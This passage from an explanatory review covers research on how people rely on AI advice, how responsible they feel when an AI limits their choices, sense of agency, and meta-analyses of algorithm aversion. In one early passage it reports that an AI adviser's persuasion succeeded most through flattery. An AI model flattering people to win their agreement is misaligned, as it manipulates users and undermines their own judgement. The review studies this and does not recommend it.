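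The fifth question was among those participants had been least sure about, with an average confidence of 21%, so about 40% would have switched by chance. On the fourth question, where they had been confident, only 35% of those who disagreed with the consistently wrong AI switched to its answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that people adopted an AI's answer less often when they were confident in their own (an odds ratio of 0.58, where 1 would mean no relationship), though it had only 27 participants. People seem most likely to act against their stated distrust of AI when they are unsure of their own answer.

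A general rating of an adviser is also a poor guide to how convincing a particular argument will be. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with the AI were more persuasive than just stating its answer, and that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. The AI persuaded more people than human advisers did (83% against 65%). The human advisers were other participants, and what they wrote differed from what the AI wrote, so the comparison doesn't isolate algorithm appreciation.

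Trust can also change without behaviour changing. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose between more accurate AI systems and more transparent ones. Whether performance was described as an accuracy rate or an error rate affected how much participants trusted the systems but not which one they chose.

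With feedback, how often people follow an AI better matches its record. Jones and colleagues report that participants who received feedback followed helpful AIs 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, participants followed helpful AIs 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that a good record gave the AI no advantage. Our radiologist may not learn for a year that a scan the AI rated as harmless showed a tumour, and by then will have read many more scans with its advice.

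## Simulated tasks: how responsible the decision-maker feels

When the missed tumour is discovered, the radiologist will have to ask how far it was their own fault. Participants in the bank scenarios only imagined being in a similar position, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not tell them who had made the mistake. Participants in a simulated decision task at least judge something they did, and they know how much choice they had.

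### A drone that crashes whatever you do

In *Don't blame me*, Faas and colleagues studied how responsible people feel when an AI limits what they can do. The 274 participants supervised an autonomous delivery drone in an online simulation. Each watched ten 40-second flight videos in which the drone had a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera. A sound signaled that the participant should take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

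A simulated AI greyed out actions that it had supposedly classified as unsafe. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups in which this left six, four, two or one of the actions open. In the first nine situations, the open actions always included the correct one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

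Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The published test statistics imply that the number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in how participants ranked on felt responsibility. It accounted for 21% of the variation in how far they thought they had caused the crash or could have prevented it, and 7% in how well they thought they understood the crash or could have foreseen it.

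The one-option group did not clearly assign the responsibility they gave up to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's abstract reports no change for the AI, but its results include a significant difference between one and six options, with group accounting for about 4% of the variation. Among observers of the driving and legal scenarios, by contrast, the AI's rating rose by more than the human's fell. Faas and colleagues did not ask about the company operating the drone, which some participants may have held responsible.

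The one-option group also made significantly fewer mistakes than the other groups. Anyone in it who accepted the AI's option got through nine situations safely before the crash. Someone who had already crashed the drone several times might feel more responsible at the end for that reason alone. The one-option group differed from the other three in both accuracy and responsibility, while those three were similar to each other on both, so the results fit either explanation.

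People with two options did no better than people with six. The AI removed the least suitable actions first, and participants would probably have avoided most of those anyway.

### The causal and epistemic conditions

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they meet two conditions. The causal condition is that the person's action or failure to act contributed to the outcome. The epistemic condition is that the person understood the situation well enough to see what might happen and how to prevent it.

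A radiologist who signs a wrong reading meets the causal condition if a different reading would have led to earlier treatment. They meet the epistemic condition only if they had a fair chance to recognise the error, for example from a visible shadow on the scan or a warning that the AI often fails on dense tissue. But a radiologist who never looked at the scan can hardly use ignorance as an excuse, because they could easily have known more.

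In the drone task, the one-option group gave lower ratings on both conditions. Yet all groups saw the same videos and sensor readings, and all six actions stayed on the screen even when some were greyed out. Participants with one option also decided faster, and they may have studied this information less carefully because little depended on it.

The final crash shows that people can feel responsible for an outcome without meeting the causal condition. No available action could have prevented the crash, so participants with six options had no more power over the outcome than those with one. They still felt more responsible because they seemed to have had a choice. Feeling this way was reasonable if they believed another action would have worked, but that belief was false. Observers make a similar mistake when they blame someone for not using a manual mode that could not have helped.

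### When a person can only approve

The one-option condition resembles a job in which a person approves or refuses whatever an AI proposes. Participants could refuse, but refusing did not resolve the situation, and they refused in only about 3% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. They argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

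Such a requirement is partly meant to ensure that somebody is responsible, but in the experiment, the people whose oversight was closest to a formality felt least responsible. Observers may disagree, since those in the triage experiments held a nurse who had to authorise every decision about as responsible as one who could only step in. They might therefore blame an approver who feels the blame is undeserved, and who might have felt too little responsibility to check carefully.

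Restricting people's choices improved accuracy only when it left a single option, which is also when the human contributed least. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human in such cases. However, their AI never ruled out the correct action before the final trial, so until then people had no AI error to correct. Being able to refuse is more useful if the AI is sometimes wrong and there is a safe alternative. For example, a nurse who refuses an AI's low-priority classification can have a doctor examine the patient. Under those conditions, people who can only approve or refuse might prevent accidents and feel responsible for doing so, but the experiment did not test this.

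Two options were enough to restore the feeling of responsibility in this experiment, although with about 68 people in each group it could have missed modest differences between two and six. A designer might therefore add a useless second option to make people feel responsible again. This would give an overseer no more real control, because the only alternative to the sensible action would be an absurd one.

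### Explanations and the price of a car

Most AI advisers, unlike the drone's AI, leave every option open. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining such advice leads people to attribute more responsibility to the AI. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could revise their first judgement after seeing the AI's. The AI was a real machine-learning model that classified 98% of test cars correctly, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time. Participants never learned how well they or the AI had done.

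Matschak and colleagues randomly chose 102 participants to also see which features of the car had pushed the AI's classification up or down. The other 98 saw only the classification. The researchers then counted good changes, where a participant replaced a wrong first answer with the AI's correct one, and bad changes, where a participant replaced a correct first answer with the AI's wrong one. Participants made an average of 0.60 good changes and 1.00 bad ones, which left them with about 0.4 fewer correct answers out of 12.

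After the last car, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how much the outcome was due to it. The table shows how much higher each average rating was with explanations, calculated from the published correlations and standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference with explanations | Correlation with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency (1–7) | +0.8 | 0.230 |
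| Trust in the AI's competence (1–7) | +0.3 | 0.097 |
| AI's responsibility for the outcome (1–7) | +0.3 | 0.100 |
| Good changes of mind (out of 12) | +0.1 | 0.039 |
| Bad changes of mind (out of 12) | +0.3 | 0.105 |

With 200 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. Random assignment therefore supports only the conclusion that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. The differences in trust, responsibility and changes of mind were all in the direction the researchers expected, but each could be due to chance.

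The paper's larger claim, that explanations increase trust in the AI's competence and shift responsibility towards it, which then leads to more bad changes, comes from a mediation analysis. People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and attributed more of the outcome to it. Both tendencies went with more bad changes. But among people with equal trust who attributed equal responsibility to the AI, those who found it more transparent made fewer bad changes. In standardised units, the paths from perceived transparency to bad changes are:

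0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) − 0.255 (direct) = 0.173

Multiplying this total by 0.192, the effect of explanations on perceived transparency, gives about 0.03. Even if every path in the model is causal, explanations would add fewer than 0.1 bad changes per person through perceived transparency. None of the corresponding paths to good changes was significant.

Another problem is that participants rated responsibility after making all 12 decisions. One of the statements they rated was that the outcome was "largely due to the AI's estimation", and anyone who had changed several answers on the AI's advice had good reason to agree. Following the AI may therefore have led people to attribute responsibility to it, which is the reverse of the model's assumption. The ratings of transparency, trust and responsibility were also closely correlated (0.63 to 0.77), so their separate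 effects are hard to estimate.

In the hiring task, explanations kept people closer to wrong scores, so they could plausibly cause harm here too. The car-price experiment is weak evidence that they cause harm by changing who seems responsible.

### AI locus of control

Lee, Cho and Woo (2024), in *A Mythic Belief Regarding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, followed people over repeated sessions on a website where they set corporate credit ratings with the help of an AI. The researchers recorded every decision and measured performance and attitudes in each session. When a belief is measured in one session and behaviour in the next, researchers can at least be sure which came first. They also proposed a new concept, "AI locus of control", which is a person's belief about how much the AI determines the outcomes of their decisions.

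This belief differs from trust because it does not imply that the AI is good or bad. Two radiologists may both think that the quality of their readings depends almost entirely on the AI, but only the one who thinks the AI is good trusts it. A radiologist may also trust the AI completely and still believe that their own skill determines the results, because they consult it only to confirm what they have already seen.

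AI locus of control is also narrower than locus of causality, which covers any cause inside or outside the actor. AI locus of control is a general belief about performance over many decisions. Because it concerns only the AI, it avoids the Causal Dimension Scale's ambiguity about which external cause a person has in mind. The name is unfortunate for the reason Weiner gave, since a belief that the AI causes the results is not a belief about who can control them. The same researchers call it "AI locus of causality" in a later article, *The Influences of AI Locus of Causality and Trust in AI* (Lee, Cho and Woo, 2026).

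According to the later article, participants' performance affected their trust in the AI but not their belief that the AI determined the results. That belief predicted how much they later adopted the AI's advice, while trust did not. People may keep following an AI because they believe it determines the results, even when their trust in it changes.

Later behaviour cannot have caused an earlier belief, so this evidence is better than the ratings in the car experiment. It still does not show that the belief caused the behaviour, because the researchers did not assign beliefs at random. Someone who habitually leaves decisions to the AI would both hold the belief and keep adopting the advice.

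Lee and colleagues infer that participants were self-serving and coped by disengaging from the task. The first inference is hard to reconcile with their finding that participants' belief about how far the AI determined the results did not change with their performance. It should have changed if participants credited themselves with good results and blamed the AI for bad ones.

Related work on the same kind of task suggests that a person's own judgement can become harder to separate from the AI's over time. In *When do individuals believe in themselves rather than in artificial intelligence*, Lee, Cho and colleagues report six studies of three sessions each, using an AI that outperformed its users. As participants gained experience, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's advice. A radiologist who has worked with a system for a year might likewise reach its answer before seeing it,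 and feel fully responsible for a judgement that the system has shaped.

### Sense of agency and how to measure it

The sense of agency is more basic than the question of who deserves blame. It is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists distinguish the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling accompanies an action without reflection, as when someone flips a switch and knows that they turned on the light. The judgement comes afterwards, when the person considers whether they caused the result.

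Researchers measure the judgement by asking people how much control they had or how far they caused an outcome. They cannot measure the feeling in the same way, because the question itself makes people reflect. Most instead use temporal binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Participants either watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it was at each event, or estimate the length of the interval between them.

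Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, used both kinds of measure. Their two online experiments analysed data from 123 and 102 people, who pressed the space bar to stop a circle growing on the screen. Participants lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it turned red first. They worked either alone or with "Bobby", a virtual partner with a smiling face who could also stop the circle. Bobby acted by itself in 30% of trials, when the circle was close to its full size, and gave no advice.

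Each key press produced a tone, and the circle changed colour about a second later. Participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought this interval had lasted, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. In the table, an interval score below 1 means they reproduced the interval as shorter than it was, and a lower score means stronger binding.

| Condition | Control, experiment 1 | Control, experiment 2 | Interval score, experiment 1 | Interval score, experiment 2 |
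|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Alone, with Bobby watching | – | 69.7 | – | 0.87 |
| With Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

With a partner who could act, people reported less control but showed stronger binding. Their score of 0.91 corresponds to reproducing an 800-millisecond interval as 728 milliseconds, compared with 784 when working alone. The analysis includes only trials in which the participant had pressed the key, so people reported less control even though Bobby had done nothing. Le and colleagues suggest that the possibility of Bobby acting complicated the decision and so reduced the conscious sense of control. But because participants could have left the job to Bobby, choosing to act may have strengthened the link between their action and its effect.

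The drop in reported control is a firmer result than the difference in binding, which was small in both experiments (d = 0.24 and 0.28). In a Bayesian analysis across the two, the data were only about three times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none. Binding also did not differ significantly between when Bobby could act and when Bobby only watched. Participants rated control, which is related to responsibility but not the same, since a person can fully control an action and still think someone else should answer for the result.

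### Can timing reveal a feeling of responsibility?

Researchers disagree about what temporal binding measures. Le and colleagues cite experiments in which it occurred without any intentional action, which suggests that people may bind any cause to its effect. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding tracked the sense of agency in pairs of people but not in pairs of a person and a computer, which is a reason for caution when the partner is a machine.

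The two measures sometimes agree. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian and colleagues (2012) found that people's estimates of the interval lengthened gradually as automation increased, and their ratings of agency changed along with them. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) found a split, but in the opposite direction from the one with Bobby. When a computer acted on people's instructions, binding showed no feeling of agency over the final outcome, yet people judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific.

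The considered judgement seems the more useful measure of responsibility, because someone who delegates a harmful act to a computer may feel nothing when pressing the key and still deserve the blame. Didion and colleagues therefore recommend that systems prompt people to reflect on their responsibility instead of relying on intuition. They also describe an earlier experiment by Coyle, similar to the drone study, in which a little computer assistance left people's sense of agency intact but a high level reduced it, even when the assistance helped them achieve their goals.

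Few agency experiments involve a person who makes the final decision. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) comes close. According to the preprint, military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they interacted with either of two AIs, which behaved differently from each other. The implicit measure of agency rose in morally challenging situations.

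These two findings rest on different comparisons, although together they resemble the split found with Bobby. Reported responsibility fell when an AI was present, and implicit agency rose when the situation was more morally difficult. The cadets may have felt more strongly that an attack was their own act because lives were at stake, whether or not an AI was involved.

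## What pooled results show

Most experiments test one kind of AI on one task with one group of people, which may be why their results so often conflict on whether people trust AI less than humans. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments by converting each result into an effect size on a common scale, such as Cohen's d, and averaging them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. One experiment can supply several effect sizes. In the analyses below, a negative d means that people responded less favourably to an AI than to a human.

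Results usually differ between studies by more than chance would produce, and this extra variation is called heterogeneity. A moderator is a feature of the studies, such as the task or the year, that may account for some of it. Researchers can't assign such features to studies at random, so finding larger effects in studies with a particular feature doesn't show that the feature caused the difference.

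Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants, counting feelings, judgements and behaviour as outcomes. The average d was −0.21, a small aversion to AI, but the true effects varied widely. Their published analysis output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.29 to −0.14 for the average and a prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78 for the true effect in a new experiment of the same kind. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour AI. The average is therefore a poor guide to how people will respond to any particular system.

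### When people favour AI

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain this variation by proposing that people favour AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Their meta-analysis of preferences for AI or a human covered 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and favoured humans otherwise (d = −0.50, −0.63 to −0.37).

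MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explains that people want a doctor or recruiter who sees them as distinct from others. This fits the worry about uniqueness neglect in the eye-clinic scenarios. It is also compatible with the Swiss survey in which people rated diagnosis as fairly objective, since a patient may think a scan has one correct reading and still want a doctor who considers their circumstances.

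The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* includes an analysis that splits situations at the median on each feature. Where personal treatment mattered less, the estimate was 0.20 for more capable AI and −0.70 for less capable AI, with positive values favouring AI. The 80% prediction interval for the 0.20 estimate runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so some experiments would still find a preference for humans. Where personal treatment mattered more, the estimates were −0.36 and −0.40, so capability made hardly any difference. Qin and colleagues also tested whether the analytical or emotional nature of the task explained when people favour AI, and found that it did not.

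Other meta-analyses support the claim about capability more clearly than the claim about personal treatment. Zehnle and colleagues report that resistance to AI was strongest when it performed worse than the human (d = −0.53), weaker when it performed equally well (−0.23) and weakest when it performed better (−0.11). Resistance was also lower for AI that recognises people's uniqueness (−0.13) than for AI that does not (−0.24), but that difference could be due to chance.

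### AI that advises and AI that acts

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, asked whether people accept AI based on its usefulness, as they would a tool, or based on the standards they apply to people, as they would an agent. They pooled 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with 119,358 participants. Acceptance included attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The average effect size was −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to −0.08).

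The results partly support each view. After adjustment for other features of the studies, acceptance was 0.28 higher for general-purpose AI than for specialised AI. This fits the tool view, whereas the agent view implies that people should prefer a specialist. But acceptance was 0.34 lower for AI that acts by itself than for AI that advises. Li and colleagues had predicted this from the agent view, reasoning that people dislike handing over control. Capability had the largest effect (0.48), and both views predict that people will prefer capable AI.

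The difference between AI that advises and AI that acts matters most for decisions like our radiologist's. Without the adjustment, this difference was 0.17. If every effect size counted equally, that would imply averages of about −0.06 for advising and −0.23 for acting. Zehnle and colleagues report similar figures, −0.05 for limited autonomy and −0.28 for extensive autonomy. The two analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, most of the average reluctance seems to concern AI that takes over the decision.

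Fewer than half of the pooled effect sizes concern AI that gives advice. Li and colleagues classified 134 of their 287 as advisory, and only 86 of the 440 in the other analysis concern AI with limited autonomy. Even the advisory studies compare an AI adviser with a human one, whereas the comparison for a patient whose radiologist uses AI is between a radiologist with AI and one without. Of the more than 80 articles that Qin and colleagues list, only one has a title that clearly refers to how people judge professionals who use decision aids. The pooled averages therefore can't settle whether doctors lose trust by consulting AI, a question on which the patient vignettes gave conflicting results.

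### Type of AI, stakes and time

Zehnle and colleagues found much stronger resistance to robots (−0.83) than to algorithms (−0.24), AI assistants (−0.22) or AI systems (−0.17). The figure for robots is based on only 13 effect sizes. It also conflicts with Qin and colleagues' finding that people prefer AI more strongly when it is a robot than when it is an algorithm, although that finding may apply only to situations in which people favour AI anyway.

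Resistance also varied by field of application. It was strongest in transport (−0.80), law and public safety (−0.45) and social welfare (−0.40), and weakest in operations and management (−0.12). In Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, Valenzuela calls the fields with the strongest resistance high-stakes. Stakes probably do not fully explain the pattern, because resistance in healthcare was close to the average (−0.19), and the overall difference between tasks with serious consequences (−0.28) and minor ones (−0.17) was not significant.

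How customers rate automated agents may depend more on the kind of risk than on its size. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) analysed how warm, competent and humanlike customers think automated and human service agents are. Customers generally rated automated agents lower, but the gap was mostly smaller for tasks that might turn out badly, such as financial advice, or might hurt the customer's self-esteem, such as private tutoring. It was mostly larger when bystanders could watch the customer struggle. Customers may see a machine as more reliable and less judgemental than a person, but awkward to use in public.

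Average attitudes have become less negative. The table shows the estimates of Zehnle and colleagues by period. Their newest studies date from 2023.

| Period | All responses | Judgements, e.g. of competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | – |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

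The earliest period has only 14 effect sizes, so the main evidence of change is the drop in resistance after 2019. In those later studies, people judged AI about as favourably as humans but still felt slightly worse about it and were slightly less inclined to use it. Li and colleagues also found an adjusted trend of 0.02 a year, which would close an average gap of 0.15 in seven or eight years.

These trends come from comparing different experiments, not from following the same people over time. Researchers may have moved on to tasks that AI does better, and the adjustment can account only for differences that someone has coded. The trends also provide little evidence about people who use chatbots every day, because the newest articles in Qin and colleagues' list date from 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year.

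### Does the method create the resistance?

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) argue in *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository* that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it. They say that effects shrink as experiments come closer to real life (higher ecological validity). The table shows their estimates for six features of the studies, taken one at a time.

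| Feature of the study | Absent | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world setting | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Incentives tied to participants' answers | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| Measure of actual behaviour | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| More than a text description | −0.20 | −0.26 |
| Each participant judges both AI and human | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| The human is an expert | 0.01 | −0.27 |

The first four features make an experiment more realistic. None made a significant difference, and two were associated with slightly more resistance. Several small effects could add up to a larger one, but these figures provide little support for the claim about realism.

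The last two features did make a significant difference, and they support the broader argument better. Resistance was twice as strong when each participant judged both an AI and a human, the design Riedl and colleagues used for their 12 vignettes. Qin and colleagues also found a stronger preference for AI in between-participant designs, where each participant judges only one, although Li and colleagues found no difference. Resistance also depends on the human's expertise. Four-fifths of the effect sizes compare AI with an expert, and the resistance disappears when the comparison is with a non-expert. This fits the X-ray task in which Rieger and colleagues included a novice.

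Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23, about as large as the average aversion itself. Changes to the setting, such as presenting the task as more objective, had the largest effect (0.55).

### Bystanders and decision-makers

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that distinguishes bystanders, who evaluate advice or other content without acting on it, from decision-makers, who have to accept or reject a recommendation. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content. For example, people rated a health plan from an AI as highly as one from a human, but were more likely to adopt the human's plan. The preference for humans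 was weaker when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little personal relevance.

A patient might agree that an AI's treatment plan is good and still want a doctor to recommend it before following it. But bystanders and decision-makers differ in more than whether they have to act. Decision-makers judge who the content comes from as well as the content itself, and the experiments on each group may have used different tasks. A single experiment that randomly assigned people to rate the same plan or decide whether to follow it would be a better test.

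These bystanders also differ from the observers in the responsibility studies, such as jurors judging a radiologist, because they judge the advice itself rather than the person who took it.

### Responsibility for AI and human partners

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either an artificial agent or a human. The agents included robots, chatbots and virtual humans, and had to perform as well as the human. The researchers took 468 effect sizes from 146 of these studies and averaged them separately for each of 23 kinds of response. They used Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

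| Response to the partner | g (95% confidence interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Agency attributed to the partner | −0.71 (−1.16 to −0.25) | 11 |
| Responsibility attributed to the partner | −0.51 (−0.72 to −0.30) | 12 |
| Trust, as people rated it | −0.11 (−0.23 to 0.01) | 25 |
| Trust, as they behaved | −0.02 (−0.16 to 0.12) | 18 |

People attributed less agency (the capacity to act intentionally) and less responsibility to artificial agents than to humans, but trusted both about equally.

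The gap in responsibility was −0.63 in the nine studies where people imagined the interaction and −0.19, which was not significant, in the three where it took place in real time. All the imagined interactions were online and all the real-time ones were in a laboratory, so either the type of interaction or the setting could explain the difference, and three studies are very few. Participants in the Berlin tasks and the drone simulation made decisions with an adviser and still rated the AI much less responsible than the human, so taking part does not reliably remove the gap.

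Zhou and colleagues worry that people who work with artificial agents may be held too accountable, but a lower rating for the AI does not necessarily mean a higher one for the person working with it. The review covers only two-party interactions and excludes observers, so it cannot show how jurors would divide responsibility among a radiologist, an AI and a hospital.

### Ratings and choices side by side

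*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these analyses to compare ratings with behaviour, pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of customers who dealt with robots, chatbots, algorithms or human staff. Customers tended to see the automated agents less favourably, but they chose and bought from them as they would from humans. This contrasts with the result for decision-makers.

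| Meta-analysis | Outcomes | Behaviour or choices compared with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Preference for AI or a human | Preference for AI weaker in behaviour |
| Li and colleagues | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | More reluctance in behaviour, but only after adjustment |
| American Marketing Association | Evaluating content or accepting advice | More reluctance when people must decide |
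| Zehnle and colleagues | Judgements, feelings and behaviour | No significant difference |
| Zhou and colleagues | 23 separate responses | Trust about equal to trust in humans on both |
| Gelbrich and colleagues | Customers' perceptions, intentions and behaviour | Less reluctance in behaviour |

Different definitions of behaviour probably explain part of the conflict. Li and colleagues count intentions to use AI as behaviour, and classify 160 of their 287 effect sizes as behavioural. Zehnle and colleagues count only 67 of 440 as measures of actual behaviour. Some of the "behavioural" reluctance that Li and colleagues report may therefore reflect stated intentions, which Gelbrich and colleagues treat separately. Before adjustment, Li and colleagues found almost the same reluctance in behaviour (−0.17) as in attitudes (−0.12). The gap grew to 0.27 only after they adjusted for 21 other features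 of the studies, so it depends heavily on the statistical model.

The choice of studies may also affect the results. Buying from a chatbot usually puts less at stake than following medical advice, so customers may overcome their doubts more easily than patients. Zhou and colleagues may have found similar trust in AI and humans partly because they required both to perform equally well, which excludes the inferior systems that people resist most. That requirement can't fully explain the result, because Zehnle and colleagues still found an aversion of −0.23 to AI that performed as well as the human. Testing how much the inclusion rules matter would require applying each set of rules to the same experiments.

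Making a choice more real also has no consistent effect. In the adjusted analysis by Li and colleagues, behavioural measures were associated with more reluctance, but rewards for good performance were associated with less (by 0.36). Zhou and colleagues found a smaller responsibility gap in real-time interactions, while two of the other analyses found no significant difference between real-world and other settings. Those two analyses included few effect sizes from real-world settings, 7 of 287 in one and 21 of 440 in the other. In the larger one, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 0.2, so real settings could more than double the average aversion or remove it.

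## How far the results hold outside the experiment

Very few of the pooled results come from real-world settings, so the meta-analyses cannot show whether people's responses to a story about a radiologist predict what radiologists, patients and jurors do. A more direct check is to run the same comparison twice, once with a hypothetical scenario and once in a real setting. Researchers have seldom done this for AI advice, but they have done it for chatbots, elections and hiring, with mixed results.

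### Reading about an AI and using one

*Vignettes or Bots* (Schuetzler, Wells and colleagues, 2026) compared people who viewed a vignette of a chatbot conversation with people who chatted with the bot themselves. Some versions added human-like cues, such as a human name and a typing indicator. These cues significantly increased anthropomorphism (the tendency to see human qualities in the chatbot) in the vignettes but had no detectable effect on it in live chats.

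A name probably stands out in a vignette because the reader has little else to go on, whereas someone in a live chat can judge the replies. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. The most common answer was the flow of the conversation, mentioned by about 32%, while 22.5% mentioned how fast the chatbot responded.

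Stronger cues can still make a chatbot seem more human in live chats. In a second experiment with 2,400 people, the most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its response speed and showed warmth. Participants rated it 0.39 points more human-like, on a five-point scale, than the most machine-like version. But they did not trust it more. In a game with real incentives, they entrusted almost the same number of points to both versions, and the researchers could rule out an effect as large as d = 0.2. Ratings of the chatbot's competence did not differ significantly either.

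These results cast most doubt on vignettes that give an AI a personality. Joo's participants blamed an AI more when the text gave it a name, hobbies and a dog. That increase might be smaller among people who had used the system, but this is only a guess, because Schuetzler and colleagues reported on anthropomorphism, not trust or responsibility.

The problem is also smaller for some roles than for others. Radiologists use the AI themselves, so reading about using it is a poor substitute. Jurors and patients don't use the AI and may not even hear about it, so a vignette leaves out less of their experience, though it still omits the courtroom or consulting room.

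Direct tests may become more common, as Schuetzler, Grimshaw and Giboney have proposed rerunning influential vignette studies as live chats. For now, research on trust relies heavily on self-report. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of studies on whether almost-human agents put people off, found 46 that measured trust only by self-report and seven that used behaviour. Five of the seven used hypothetical scenarios or static descriptions of agents. The other two had people interact with an agent but assessed its competence.

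### Hypothetical choices and real ones

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used an unusually good benchmark: Swiss votes on citizenship applications. Until 2003, some municipalities decided these applications by secret ballot, and voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant. In 2014, the researchers showed profiles of invented applicants to 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. The profiles covered the information in the leaflets, such as age, education and country of origin.

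In the real votes, applicants' country of origin mattered most. Rejection rates for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points higher than for similar applicants from the Netherlands. The table shows, for each survey format, how far the effects of all the attributes were from their effects in the real votes.

| Survey format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Participants who accepted everyone |
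|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants, in text | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant, in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant, in text | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two applicants, must choose one | 4 | 21 | – |
| Same, with university students and staff | 7 | 28 | – |

The best format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. The single text vignette looked most like the real leaflets, but none of the effects it measured for applicants' origin was distinguishable from zero. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people paid less attention to it. Participants who saw applicants in pairs spent about 60% more time on the task, and fewer of them accepted every applicant. If inattention explains the vignette's results, holding readers' attention matters more than making the text look authentic.

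Voters rejected 37% of the actual applicants, but even the best format predicted only 21%. Yamamoto told MIT News that real decisions have components that surveys lack. A mock-jury study probably has the same weakness, which is a reason to trust the difference in jurors' responses between two versions of a case more than the percentage for either version.

A German study of hiring is less encouraging. In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to companies advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same companies to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, and 480 responded. A Turkish name lowered the chance of a real invitation by 7 percentage points but made no difference in the survey.

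Reluctance to admit to discrimination can explain at most part of the mismatch between the survey and employers' real behaviour, because the two also differed on a less sensitive detail. Having dropped out of university made no significant difference to real applications but lowered applicants' scores in the survey by 5 points. The survey matched real behaviour no better among employers who took more time, seemed less concerned about making a good impression or found the applicants realistic. High realism ratings therefore don't guarantee that a vignette predicts behaviour.

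The two studies may differ because they asked people to do different things. Voting on a stranger's citizenship requires little of the voter, much like answering a survey, whereas an interview takes an employer time and money. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that vignettes may better predict decisions that require little of the person making them. They also point out that researchers developed the method to study judgements and norms, and recommend keeping it for that purpose.

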